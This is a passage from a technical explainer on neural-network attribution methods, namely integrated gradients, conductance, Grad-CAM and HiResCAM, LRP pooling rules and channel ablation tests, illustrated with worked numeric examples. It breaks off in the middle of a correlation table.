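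Straight-line scores and conductance are still invariant to how the layers outside the chosen one are implemented. Neither depends on how the layers above compute the target from the activations. Conductance also doesn't depend on how the layers below compute the activations from the image, provided that they produce the same activations all along the path. The Rescale rule lacks even this restricted invariance, because its scores can change when a designer rewrites the upper layers without changing what they compute.

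### Is the method unique?

Part of the appeal of integrated gradients was the claim by Sundararajan and colleagues that no other method meets a set of reasonable requirements. They first claimed that only path methods, which integrate gradients along some path, satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and the requirement that an input with no effect on the function scores 0. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values.

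Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first claim is false as stated. The claim relied on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project, in which more demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. But a neural network's output can fall as an input rises, and attribution scores can be negative. Without the theorem's restrictions, the requirements also allow paths on which an input overshoots and turns back.

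The repair adds a requirement called non-decreasing positivity. If the target never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values, no input may have a negative score. The methods that satisfy the full list are exactly those that average over paths on which no input reverses direction. These include both integrated gradients and the Shapley value.

The second claim also fails. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report a counterexample by Lerma and Lucas, a path that is straight whenever two inputs have equal values and bends otherwise. The symmetry requirement applies only to inputs with equal values, so it can't exclude such a path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore uniqueness by also requiring that the scores stay the same when an input changes units, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use a single path that never turns back, only the one with the straight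 path satisfies both requirements.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give characterisations that don't assume a path. One uses proportionality, which requires each input's score to be proportional to its value when the target depends only on the sum of the inputs. In the two-channel network, the weighted contributions of A and B are 6 and −2, so their scores must be in that ratio and add up to 3, which gives 4.5 and −1.5. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for the inputs of a network, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best.

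These results support the straight line at a hidden layer, where the activations are the inputs of the upper part. They don't carry over to conductance, because a neuron's activation can rise and then fall while the image moves steadily. Suppose that h₁ rises from 0 to 1 as before, but a second neuron rises from 0 to 1 by the midpoint and returns to 0 at the end. If the target is the product of the two, it is 0 at both ends, and the straight line gives both neurons a score of 0. Conductance gives h₁ a score of 0.5 and the second neuron −0.5. The second neuron gets this negative score although it is inactive on both the baseline and the actual image, and raising its activation could never lower the target. Dhamdhere and colleagues don't claim that conductance is unique, but defend it as a mathematically natural way to split the integrated gradients of the pixels.

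## Summing scores over image positions

All three families of methods score single neurons, so an analyst scores a channel by summing its neurons' scores over all image positions. The sum is the natural choice for a complete method, because the channel totals then also add up to the change in the target.

Another argument for the sum does not rely on completeness. Suppose each channel has a factor that multiplies all its activations, equal to 1 in normal operation and 0 when the channel is off. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) includes a similar on-off switch in its description of a network. A small change in the factor changes every activation in proportion to its size, so the target's gradient with respect to the factor is Σ aᵢ × ∂T/∂aᵢ. Since the factor is normally 1, multiplying it by its gradient gives the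 same sum, so summing over positions scores the channel as if it were a single unit.

Positive and negative scores can cancel in the sum, though. A channel that raises the target at one position and lowers it by the same amount at another scores 0, just like a channel that never responded.

### Four recipes for a channel score

Suppose a channel has activations of 4, 0, 2 and 2 at four positions, and the gradients of the target with respect to these activations are 1, −1, −1 and 0. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives 4, 0, −2 and 0. The table shows four ways to turn these numbers into one score, where gᵢ is the gradient at position i.

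| Recipe | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Summed product | Σ aᵢgᵢ | 2 |
| Average-gradient score | (Σ aᵢ) × mean(g) | 8 × −0.25 = −2 |
| Absolute sum | Σ \|aᵢgᵢ\| | 6 |
| Pruning score | \|mean(aᵢgᵢ)\| | 0.5 |

The summed product and the average-gradient score have opposite signs. If the target is a weighted sum of the activations, with the gradients as weights, removing the channel lowers it by exactly 2, so the summed product is correct. The average gradient is negative because two of the four positions have a gradient of −1. But the channel responds most strongly at the position where the gradient is +1, and averaging the gradient before multiplying ignores which activation goes with which gradient.

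The covariance of activation and gradient measures how well they match across positions. It is the mean of their products minus the product of their means:

cov(a, g) = mean(aᵢgᵢ) − mean(a) × mean(g)

Multiplying by the number of positions, N, and rearranging gives

Σ aᵢgᵢ = (Σ aᵢ) × mean(g) + N × cov(a, g)

The summed product equals the average-gradient score plus N times the covariance. In the example, the mean product is 0.5 and the product of the means is 2 × −0.25 = −0.5, so the covariance is 1. With four positions, N times the covariance is 4, which is the difference between the average-gradient score of −2 and the summed product of 2.

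The two scores agree whenever the covariance is 0, which is always true when the gradient is the same at every position. In the two-channel network, all of A's neurons have a gradient of 0.75 and all of B's have −0.5, so both scores are 6 for A and −2 for B. A uniform gradient also prevents cancellation within a channel, because activations after a ReLU are never negative. The absolute sums are therefore 6 and 2, and the pruning scores are a quarter of those, 1.5 and 0.5.

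### The average gradient in Grad-CAM

The averaged gradient is best known from the heatmap method Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). The method averages the gradient of the class's logit over each channel's positions, usually in the last convolutional layer, and uses the result as the channel's weight. It then multiplies each channel's activation map by its weight, adds the maps together and applies a ReLU to keep only the positive values. A survey of medical imaging, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025), still defines the weight this way.

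The weight measures sensitivity, so ranking channels by weight alone ignores how active each channel was. Multiplying the weight by the channel's summed activation gives the average-gradient score, which is the total the channel adds to the heatmap before the final ReLU.

Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks that end by averaging each channel over the whole image and applying one linear layer, as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets do. The averaging gives each channel the same gradient at every position, so taking the gradient's mean loses no information. In other networks, and in lower layers, the gradient can differ from position to position.

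Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that each channel's part of a Grad-CAM map is a scaled copy of its activation map, so an active channel can't count for the class at one position and against it at another. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies activation by gradient at each position and then adds up the channels. When the last convolutional layer feeds a single linear layer, the values in this map add up to the logit minus its bias, and so do the channel scores obtained by summing each channel's products over positions. Draelos and Carin don't guarantee this for earlier layers or for networks that end in several dense layers.

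Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps on photographs of 20 types of object, using networks without the final averaging. Crowdworkers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger for 16 of the 20 types. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the outlines of the objects. Draelos and Carin don't consider the better overlap an advantage, because a network can recognise a train by its tracks, and an accurate map would then highlight the tracks. They also show chest scans where Grad-CAM highlights the heart and body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs for the same network and scan.

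A position that has no effect on the target can also receive a nonzero score. In the example above, the fourth position has a gradient of 0, but its Grad-CAM value is 2 × −0.25 = −0.5. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) traces this fault to gradients that vary over positions, and describes such gradients as common in deeper layers.

*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) corrects the channel weights but keeps a single weight per channel. Its method, XGrad-CAM, replaces the plain average of the gradients with an average weighted by the channel's activation at each position. The four activations make up 50%, 0%, 25% and 25% of the channel's total, so the weighted average gradient is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Multiplying this by the summed activation of 8 gives 2, which matches the summed product. XGrad-CAM therefore gives the channel the right total, but its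 heatmap still spreads that total in proportion to the activations.

Plain averaging may give a more stable score when the gradient varies over positions mainly because of noise, since the covariance term it leaves out is then mostly noise. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest robustness to noise as a possible reason why the average gradient located objects slightly better than the maximum gradient (59.65% error against 59.96%). But when a network uses a channel differently in different parts of the image, the covariance term contains that difference. The scores with and without the covariance term come from the same backward pass, so an analyst can calculate both and treat a large gap between them as a reason to inspect the individual positions.

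### Absolute values and the pruning score

Taking absolute values before adding prevents cancellation. In the example, the absolute sum of 6 shows that the channel has larger effects than its net score of 2 suggests. However, it does not show whether the channel helps or hurts, and the channel totals no longer add up to the target. Noise also inflates the absolute sum, because random fluctuations in the gradient all increase it instead of tending to cancel as they do in an ordinary sum.

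Keeping separate totals for each channel's positive and negative contributions avoids having to choose between the net score and the absolute sum, because both can be computed from the two totals. The example channel has totals of 4 and −2, so its net score is 4 − 2 = 2 and its absolute sum is 4 + 2 = 6.

Molchanov and colleagues take the absolute value after averaging over positions. They wanted to make networks smaller by deleting the least important channels, so they use the gradient of the training loss, a measure of the network's error. For each training image, they average the products of activation and gradient over a channel's positions and take the absolute value. They then average these values over the images. Effects at different positions of one image can cancel, which makes sense because deleting the channel removes them all together. Effects on different images can't cancel,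 so a channel whose mean product is 0.5 on one image and −0.5 on another gets a pruning score of 0.5.

Without the absolute value, the score would give little information about a trained network. Training pushes the average gradient of the loss towards zero, so the signed scores also tend to average about zero over many images. The average absolute value still shows how widely a channel's scores spread around zero.

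Molchanov and colleagues also tested whether the sign should count when choosing channels to delete. They used VGG-16, retrained to recognise 200 species of bird, and measured how the loss changed when they removed each of its 4,224 channels in turn. They then deleted channels in a fixed order without further training. Training accuracy stayed higher when they started with the channels whose removal changed the loss least, in either direction, than when they started with those whose removal reduced it most. The researchers attribute this surprising result to instability that builds up when many large changes combine. The size of the effect was therefore a better guide than its sign for deleting channels in bulk, although explaining a single prediction still requires the sign.

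### Sum or mean across layers

Dividing each channel's sum by its number of positions doesn't change the ranking within a layer, where every channel has the same number of positions, but it can completely change the ranking across layers. VGG-16 has four pooling layers between its first and last convolutional layers, and each one halves the width and height of the grid. A channel in the first layer therefore has 256 times as many positions as one in the last. If two such channels have the same summed product, the early channel's mean is only 1/256 of the late channel's.

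The sum is the right scale for a whole channel's contribution because it estimates the effect of setting the entire channel to 0. The mean is the average contribution per position.

In the bird network, the pruning score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the measured effect of removing a channel within layers, but only 0.14 when Molchanov and colleagues ranked the channels from all layers together. They then divided each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer, which raised the correlation across layers to 0.73. In AlexNet, a smaller network, trained on flowers, the same correction raised it from 0.37 to 0.75.

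Averaging over positions probably contributed to the low figures. Channels in the early layers of the bird network tended to matter more, and the mean shrinks their scores most. The per-layer correction removes constant factors within a layer, so the sum and the mean give identical rankings after it is applied. But it also gives every layer the same overall weight, even if some layers affect the target more than others. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, later proposed scores they describe as consistent in scale across layers.

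### Positive and negative contributions in ResNet-50

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, used channel sums to study a whole network. They ran ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and scored the neurons in its successive blocks with integrated gradients, using each image's highest logit as the target. They cite completeness as the reason for summing over positions, but completeness holds only approximately with the 10 integration steps they used. Scoring all 16 blocks took about 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of activation times gradient.

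In every block, a few channels accounted for a larger share of the total contribution than of the total activation. Contributions were also more concentrated in blocks closer to the output. Many channels that respond to an image therefore have little effect on the predicted class.

To study cancellation, Melander and colleagues separated the positive and negative contributions at each position before summing. In early layers the two totals were highly correlated, so channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. These largely cancel in the net score, so a channel with totals of 10 and −9 gets the same score as one with totals of 1 and 0. In later layers the correlation weakened, and channels were more likely to have mainly positive or mainly negative contributions.

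They suggest that early channels contribute with both signs because edges and textures at neighbouring positions are similar, and the network needs to remove this redundancy. Some cells in the retina work similarly: they respond to light at the centre of a small region, and light around it inhibits them. Noise could also explain the mixed signs. If the gradient changes sign almost at random between positions, any strongly active channel will have large totals of both signs. Gradients are noisier far from the output, so noise would also produce a correlation that weakens with depth.

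Melander and colleagues then looked for groups of channels that contribute together. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from a small selection of learned patterns. Each input was the list of channel scores for one image. Each pattern, which they call a mode, has a weight for every channel. By default, they used three times as many modes as channels. The reconstructions captured 85% of the variance in the scores on average.

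The modes describe only positive contributions. According to the formulas in the supplement, this step sums each channel's scores over image positions, then replaces negative totals with 0. A channel whose positive scores add up to 4 and negative scores to −5 has a total of −1, so it drops out even though it has a strong positive effect somewhere in the image.

Modes learned from contributions matched individual ImageNet classes more closely than modes learned from activations, especially in the middle layers. They also matched classes better than single channels did. The autoencoder was not given class labels, but contributions still had an advantage over activations because each contribution depends on the gradient of the predicted class's logit, which adds information about that class.

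The removal experiments are a stronger test. For each class, Melander and colleagues found the best-matching mode and removed the channels with the largest weights in it. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the black widow spider, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only those channels, the network could still recognise the spider but not other classes. Across classes, contribution modes were more reliable than activation modes for finding the channels needed to recognise a class, and fewer channels had to be removed to stop the network recognising it. The selectivity rose sharply between blocks 6 and 7.

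Removing the channels in the dog-related modes of blocks 12 to 15 also eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs, a broader category, with little effect on other images. These experiments support using contributions instead of activations to choose channels. They do not show how much the modes improve on a plain list of the channels that contribute most to the class on average, because the comparison was with activation modes.

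The researchers applied the same approach to a model of the retina, in which each channel stands for a type of cell, and to a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches. For the transformer, they summed the scores over patches. Removing the selected units was less effective in the transformer than in ResNet-50, and the researchers did not establish whether another way of combining the patches would be better.

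### Channels, positions and groups

Summing a block of neuron scores over positions gives a score for each channel, and summing the same block over channels gives a heatmap, which has a score for each position. For the two-channel network, activation times gradient produces the following block.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Channel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
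| B | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −2 |
| Position score | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |

Scores can cancel whether they are summed over channels or over positions. A heatmap would leave the bottom-left position blank, although both channels affect the target there. The channel scores show that B opposes the target, but not at which positions.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls both summaries "extremely lossy". The article also groups neurons by matrix factorisation, which loses less information because each group combines certain channels with certain positions. The software arranges the layer's activations in a table with one row per position and one column per channel, then approximates the table as the sum of a few simpler ones. Each simpler table represents one group and comes from multiplying a list of position weights by a list of channel weights. The article uses a version in which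 all the weights are zero or positive, which suits activations after a ReLU.

A channel can belong to several groups, so its responses to a dog and a cat in the same photograph can receive separate scores. A code example built on Lucid, the software library used for the article's displays, divides one GoogLeNet layer into six groups for a photograph of both animals. The groups are ordered from left to right in the image and scored by activation times gradient. The two leftmost groups score 3.7 and 3.8 for Labrador retriever and −0.5 and −0.3 for tiger cat. The two rightmost groups score −0.5 and −2.1 for Labrador retriever and 1.2 and 0.8 for tiger cat.

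Olah and colleagues recommend choosing what to factorise depending on what the analyst wants to show: activations for what the network detected, gradients for what would change its behaviour, and attribution scores for what caused its present behaviour. Groups based on activations alone can still contain contributions that cancel, because they are formed without the gradient. Olah and colleagues also describe a variant that divides each activation according to its attribution to several groups in another layer. This tends to put a channel's activations into separate groups when their attributions differ between positions. They were not confident that this was the best method.

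Each image needs its own factorisation, and the resulting groups apply only to that image, so they are unsuitable for comparing a channel's role across a dataset. The modes of Melander and colleagues apply to every image, but they contain no positions because the method sums scores over positions before applying the autoencoder.

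## How pooling layers change the scores

A pooling layer combines several positions of a channel into one number, so an attribution method has to divide that number's score among the positions. The main methods divide it the same way for average pooling but not for max pooling, where the choice of rule affects the scores of every channel in the layers below.

### Average pooling

Let p be the mean of the N activations in a window. Raising one activation slightly raises p by 1/N of that amount, so by the chain rule every position has the same gradient:

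∂T/∂aᵢ = (1/N) × ∂T/∂p

Multiplying by the activation, and using p = Σₖ aₖ / N, gives

score of neuron i = (aᵢ/N) × ∂T/∂p = (aᵢ / Σₖ aₖ) × (p × ∂T/∂p)

The last bracket is the score of the pooled value, so each neuron receives a share of that score proportional to its activation. In the two-channel network, this splits A's score of 6 into 3, 0, 1.5 and 1.5.

LRP's rule 0 gives the same split, since neuron i's fraction (aᵢ/N)/p equals aᵢ/Σₖ aₖ. The gamma and z-plus rules do too, since all the weights are positive and equal. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 would double the relevance if applied literally, because after a ReLU the window has no negative contributions to subtract. Integrated gradients also gives proportional shares when the path is a straight line from zero activations. From any other baseline, each share is proportional to the change in the neuron's activation.

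The proportional split still depends on a hidden baseline. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) apply deep Taylor decomposition to pooling layers. They look for the root point, where the pooled value is 0, along a line on which that value changes linearly. Scaling all four of A's activations down to 0 gives the proportional shares. Subtracting 2 from every activation also brings the mean to 0, but it changes every neuron by the same amount, so each would score 1.5, including the inactive one. Scaling is the more natural choice because subtracting 2 makes the inactive neuron's activation negative, which a ReLU can't produce.

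### Global average pooling and class activation mapping

In the networks that suit class activation mapping (CAM), global average pooling reduces each channel to its mean and one linear layer combines the means. The logit of a class is then

logit = Σ_c w_c × mean(channel c) + b

where w_c is the weight from channel c to the class and b is the bias. Each of the channel's N neurons has a gradient of w_c/N, so

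score of channel c = Σᵢ aᵢ × w_c/N = w_c × mean(channel c)

The channel scores add up to the logit minus its bias. Each score equals the drop in the logit when its channel is set to zero, because the logit is linear in the channel means. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero activations and LRP under rule 0 give the same scores. The z-plus rule gives different scores because it assigns zero to any channel with a negative weight.

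CAM's heatmap keeps the positions separate. It is the sum of the channels' activation maps, each multiplied by w_c, and its average over all positions is the logit minus the bias. Zhou and colleagues introduced CAM in 2016. In a Stanford lecture, Katanforoosh shows how to adapt a network that ends in a flattening step and three dense layers by replacing them with global average pooling and one dense layer. The new dense layer needs training, so the scores describe the adapted network, not the original.

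For networks that already end this way, an analyst can score the last convolutional layer's channels for all 1,000 ImageNet classes using one forward pass and the table of class weights, with no backward pass. This works only for that layer, because earlier layers affect the logit through further ReLUs.

### Max pooling

Suppose the two-channel network uses global max pooling instead of averaging. The largest activation is 4 in channel A and 3 in channel B, so

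y = ReLU(3 × 4 − 2 × 3 − 1) = ReLU(12 − 6 − 1) = 5

Channel A now scores 12, channel B −6 and the bias −1. A small change in A's neuron with activation 4 changes the maximum by the same amount, while a small change in any of A's other neurons does not change it. The gradients in A are therefore 3, 0, 0 and 0, and activation times gradient assigns the whole score of 12 to the top-left position.

Bach and colleagues used the same winner-take-all rule for max pooling in the original version of LRP. With this rule, the equality between rule 0 and activation times gradient also holds for ReLU networks with max pooling.

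*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) applies LRP to a convolutional network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. The network takes each channel's maximum over the entire post, and LRP passes all of the channel's relevance to the short run of words that produced that maximum. If a channel detects mentions of spacecraft and a post contains ten of them, only the one that activates the channel most strongly receives a score through that channel.

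Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, recommend sharing the relevance in proportion to activation instead:

Rᵢ = (aᵢ / Σₖ aₖ) × R

Here R is the relevance of the pooled value. Average pooling follows this rule automatically. Some programs divide the gradient in the same proportions and then multiply it by the activation, which gives a different result. The table compares the three procedures for channel A.

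| Procedure | Top left (4) | Top right (0) | Bottom left (2) | Bottom right (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Share the relevance | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Share the gradient, then multiply | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9 |

### The continuity argument

The case for sharing relevance is that nearly identical inputs should have nearly identical explanations. Suppose A's bottom-left neuron had an activation of 3.99 instead of 2. Winner-take-all would still give the top-left neuron all 12. If the bottom-left activation then rose to 4.01, the bottom-left neuron would receive all 12.03 and the top-left neuron 0, even though y rose by only 0.03. Under proportional sharing, both neurons would score about 4.8 before and after the change.

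Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two positive inputs without a pooling layer. The gradient-based scores jump where the inputs are equal, while the z-plus rule gives a smooth transition. In their network, z-plus gives the smaller input half its own value and the larger input the rest. For inputs of 4 and 2, the scores are 3 and 1, whereas sharing the output in proportion to activation would give 2.67 and 1.33. Both methods are continuous but give different scores for the same function, so an LRP score can depend on whether a designer builds a maximum from ReLUs or uses a pooling layer.

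They also moved a handwritten 2 across the input of a trained convolutional network and tracked how much relevance fell in each quarter of the image. The network's output varied little. The gradient-based scores fluctuated strongly, while those from their preferred LRP rules changed fairly smoothly. The test compared complete sets of rules on one digit, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the pooling rule.

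A continuous score can still misrepresent what each neuron did. Proportional sharing gives half of A's score to the two neurons with activation 2, yet removing either or both of them leaves y at 5. They would matter only if the stronger neuron were missing. The neurons' Shapley values for the sum inside the final ReLU are 8, 0, 2 and 2. These values give the two neurons some credit for their backup role, but less than proportional sharing does.

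*From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) derives a compromise for pooling functions that approximate a maximum or minimum smoothly. For a smooth maximum, the share of neuron i is

exp(βaᵢ) / Σₖ exp(βaₖ)

where β sets how closely the function follows the true maximum. The shares add up to 1, so the rule conserves relevance, and most of it goes to the strongest neuron. With β = 1, A's 12 would divide into 9.31, 0.17, 1.26 and 1.26. A large β approaches winner-take-all, and a β near 0 approaches equal sharing. Unlike proportional sharing, this rule gives a little relevance to the inactive neuron.

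Some networks use a pooling function between the sum and the maximum:

p = (Σᵢ aᵢ^q)^(1/q)

The formula gives the sum when q = 1 and approaches the maximum as q grows. Kauffmann and colleagues used q = 2 in one of their anomaly detectors. Differentiating the formula and multiplying by the activation gives neuron i a share of aᵢ^q / Σₖ aₖ^q. For channel A with q = 2, the shares are two thirds, zero, one sixth and one sixth. Montavon and colleagues recommend proportional sharing for this whole family, which would give one half, zero, one quarter and one quarter. LRP and activation times gradient therefore give different shares here, even under rule 0.

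Montavon and colleagues also recommend training networks with sum or average pooling if they will be analyzed with LRP. This avoids having to choose a rule, but it doesn't help an analyst studying a network already trained with max pooling.

### Why sharing the gradient loses part of the score

Multiplying every activation in a window by a positive number multiplies its mean, its maximum and any of the pooling functions between them by the same number. Euler proved that for functions with this property, the activations times the function's derivatives add up to the function's value. A channel's total under activation times gradient is therefore the same immediately before and after the pooling layer.

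Sharing the gradient breaks this link because the shared numbers are no longer the derivatives of the maximum. A neuron's score becomes aᵢ × (aᵢ/Σₖ aₖ) × ∂T/∂p, and the total for the window is

(Σᵢ aᵢ² / Σᵢ aᵢ) × ∂T/∂p

The fraction is an average of the activations that gives stronger neurons more weight. In channel A it is 24/8 = 3, compared with a maximum of 4, so the total is 3 × 3 = 9. Channel B's score shrinks in magnitude, from −6 to −5.

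The fraction equals the maximum only if all the active neurons in the window are equally active. Otherwise it is smaller, by up to a third in a 2 by 2 window and up to half in a 3 by 3 window. This reduction varies from window to window, so it can change the ranking of the channels as well as the size of their scores. It happens again at every pooling layer on the way down.

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) uses this procedure to smooth the maps of RectGrad, a method that applies a threshold to the gradient at each ReLU and tends to leave rough edges. The loss may be acceptable in a heatmap, where the pattern matters more than the total, but sharing the relevance is safer for channel scores because the total must be right.

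### Checkerboard patterns

GoogLeNet's max pooling layers use windows three positions wide that move two positions at a time, so the windows overlap. In a row of seven positions, the windows cover positions 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. Positions 3 and 5 belong to two windows each, and the others to one. On a two-dimensional grid, a position away from the edge belongs to one, two or four windows. Each window passes its gradient only to the neuron with the largest value, so a neuron in four windows can receive gradient from up to four, while a neuron in one window can receive it from only one. This produces a regular checkerboard in the gradient, independent of the image. The position of the largest value also varies from window to window, which adds irregular noise.

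*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes two corrections to keep these patterns out of its scores for image positions. It shares each window's gradient among the inputs in proportion to their activations, and it cancels the remaining checkerboard. The second correction is necessary because sharing doesn't correct for overlapping windows. If all the activations and incoming gradients were equal, positions in four, two and one windows would still receive gradients in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. Dividing each position's gradient by the number of windows that contain it would cancel this part of the pattern, but the article's text doesn't describe how its own correction works.

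The code example for neuron groups, built on Lucid, has an option to replace an operation's gradient but does not use it. The scores it prints for the photograph of a dog and a cat therefore come from ordinary winner-take-all gradients.

Code that is meant to share the gradient in proportion to activation may not do exactly that. *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, a question on the PyTorch forum, includes a program adapted from TensorFlow code that the post does not identify. It replaces the maximum with the weighted average Σa²/Σa, plus a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero, and backpropagates through that. Writing m for the weighted average and ignoring the constant, the derivative with respect to neuron i is

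(2aᵢ − m) / Σₖ aₖ

For channel A, m is 3, and multiplying the derivatives by the incoming gradient of 3 gives 1.875, −1.125, 0.375 and 0.375. The scores are 7.5, 0, 0.75 and 0.75. They add up to 9, as they would with strictly proportional gradients, but the strongest neuron gets a larger share. The inactive neuron gets a negative gradient because raising its activation would lower the weighted average, although doing so could never lower the maximum. This error doesn't affect the scores in A because the neuron's activation is 0. A weakly active neuron, with an activation below m/2, would receive a score of the wrong sign.

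Scores can show a checkerboard pattern even when only one pooling layer follows the scored neurons. In *Towards Better Understanding*, Rao (2022) tested attributions on grids of several images. At the last convolutional layer, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation were very noisy, with a checkerboard-like pattern that Rao traces to the max pooling after that layer. Strided convolutions have the same problem, but the corrections in *Smooth Deep Saliency* gave smoother gradients in the hidden layers of ImageNet classifiers and of networks that detect tumours in tissue scans.

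Another remedy keeps the same backward pass but averages heatmaps over shifted copies of the image. For LRP heatmaps with artefacts from a large stride, Montavon and colleagues suggest shifting the image by a few pixels in various directions, computing a heatmap for each shift, and realigning the heatmaps before averaging them. The shifts place each part of the image at different positions in the pooling grid. This requires one forward and one backward pass per shift.

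### Effects on lower channels

Winner-take-all and proportional sharing both give channel A a total of 12, so an analyst who scores only A could use either. The choice matters if the backward pass continues to earlier layers.

Suppose that two channels in the layer below, C and D, drive A. Channel C alone produces the activation of 4 in the top-left position, and channel D alone produces the two activations of 2 in the bottom row. The three procedures then give the lower channels these scores:

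| Procedure | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Share the relevance | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Share the gradient, then multiply | 6 | 3 | 9 |

D is scored as either irrelevant to the target or as important as C, depending on whether the pooling rule is winner-take-all or shares the relevance, though A's score is the same either way. Removing D alone would leave y at 5, as winner-take-all predicts. Removing C would lower A's maximum from 4 to 2 rather than to 0, because D would then supply the maximum, so winner-take-all overstates how much depends on C. Sharing the relevance better shows which lower channels detect the same thing as A, while winner-take-all better shows which one set the value that the network passed on.

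In VGG-16, a score for the first convolutional layer passes back through every pooling layer, and the chosen rule applies at each one. Concept relevance propagation and other methods that trace scores from channel to channel also depend on this rule. An analyst comparing traces from two programs therefore needs to check their rules for both pooling and convolutional layers.

### Integrated gradients when the winner changes

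Integrated gradients needs no special rule for max pooling. At each point of the path, it uses the ordinary gradient, which passes only to the neuron with the largest value in the pooling window. A neuron therefore receives attribution only for changes in its value while that value is the largest.

Along the straight path that Integrated Gradients takes from zero activations, all activations grow in proportion, so the same neuron always has the largest activation in its pooling window. In the max-pooling example, the sum inside the ReLU is 12t − 6t − 1, which is positive for the last five sixths of the path. Channel A therefore scores 5/6 × 12 = 10 and channel B scores −5, which add up to y. The top-left neuron receives all of A's 10. Averaging the gradient corrects for the ReLU here but doesn't spread the score over positions. When two activations are nearly equal, a small change can still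 move the score from one neuron to the other.

With another baseline, the neuron with the largest activation can change along the line from baseline to input. Suppose A's bottom-left neuron is 1 at the baseline and the other three are 0, and let the target be the sum inside the ReLU. At point t on the line, the bottom-left activation is 1 + t and the top-left activation is 4t. The bottom-left neuron is larger until t = 1/3, where both equal 4/3. By then it has risen by 1/3, so it scores 3 × 1/3 = 1. The top-left neuron gets no credit for its rise from 0 to 4/3, but it scores 3 × (4 − 4/3) = 8 for its rise from 4/3 to 4. The total of 9 matches the change in the target, since A's maximum rose from 1 to 4.

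A neuron that has the largest activation in its pool early on the path gets a negative score if its activation falls. If the bottom-left neuron started at 3 and ended at 2, it would have the largest activation until t = 0.6 and score 3 × −0.6 = −1.8. The top-left neuron would score 4.8, so the two scores would sum to 3, again matching the change in the target. The bottom-left neuron would get its negative score even though, on the actual image, a small change in its activation has no effect on the target.

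A baseline that gives the neurons different activations also removes the jump in scores at near-ties. If neuron A starts higher than neuron B but finishes slightly lower, B is higher only at the very end of the path and receives a score close to 0. As their final activations get closer, the crossing moves smoothly towards t = 1, so the scores change smoothly too. With a baseline of zero, the two neurons start level, and whichever finishes slightly higher is higher along the whole path. If they also finish level, the whole path runs along a kink, and the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

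With conductance, the winner can change several times in one window because the path of the activations bends. A program with a limited number of steps misplaces each change slightly. In the example where the bottom-left neuron rises from 1 to 2, taking ten steps and using the gradient at the end of each gives scores of 0.9 and 8.4 instead of 1 and 8. Their sum is 0.3 too high, and the entire error comes from the step in which the winner changes.

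## Tests against removing the channel

The table compares each method's scores for the two channels of the running example with the effect of zeroing each channel. In the last column, the first row gives the drop in y when both channels are zeroed together, and the other rows give the sum of the two scores.

| | A | B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| Activation times gradient, LRP rule 0 and alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1) | 6 | −2 | 4 |
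| LRP, epsilon rule (ε = 1) | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| LRP, gamma rule (γ = 0.5) | 4.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from zero activations, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule, Shapley values | 4 | −1 | 3 |

No method can match the first row in all three columns, because 3 and −2 don't add up to 3. Activation times gradient is right only about B. The z-plus rule is right about A and about the pair, but it misses B's effect. Integrated gradients is right only about the pair. An experimenter who removes channels one by one may therefore prefer a different method from one who removes them in groups. Researchers have run both kinds of test on trained networks.

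### Single filters

In 2018 Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores with ablation on 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph they took the ten highest-scoring of GoogLeNet's 5,484 filters, removed them one at a time and recorded the drop in the predicted class's logit. They ran a similar comparison on 100 sentences with a small convolutional network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the Pearson correlations between scores and drops.

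| Score | GoogLeNet | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 |
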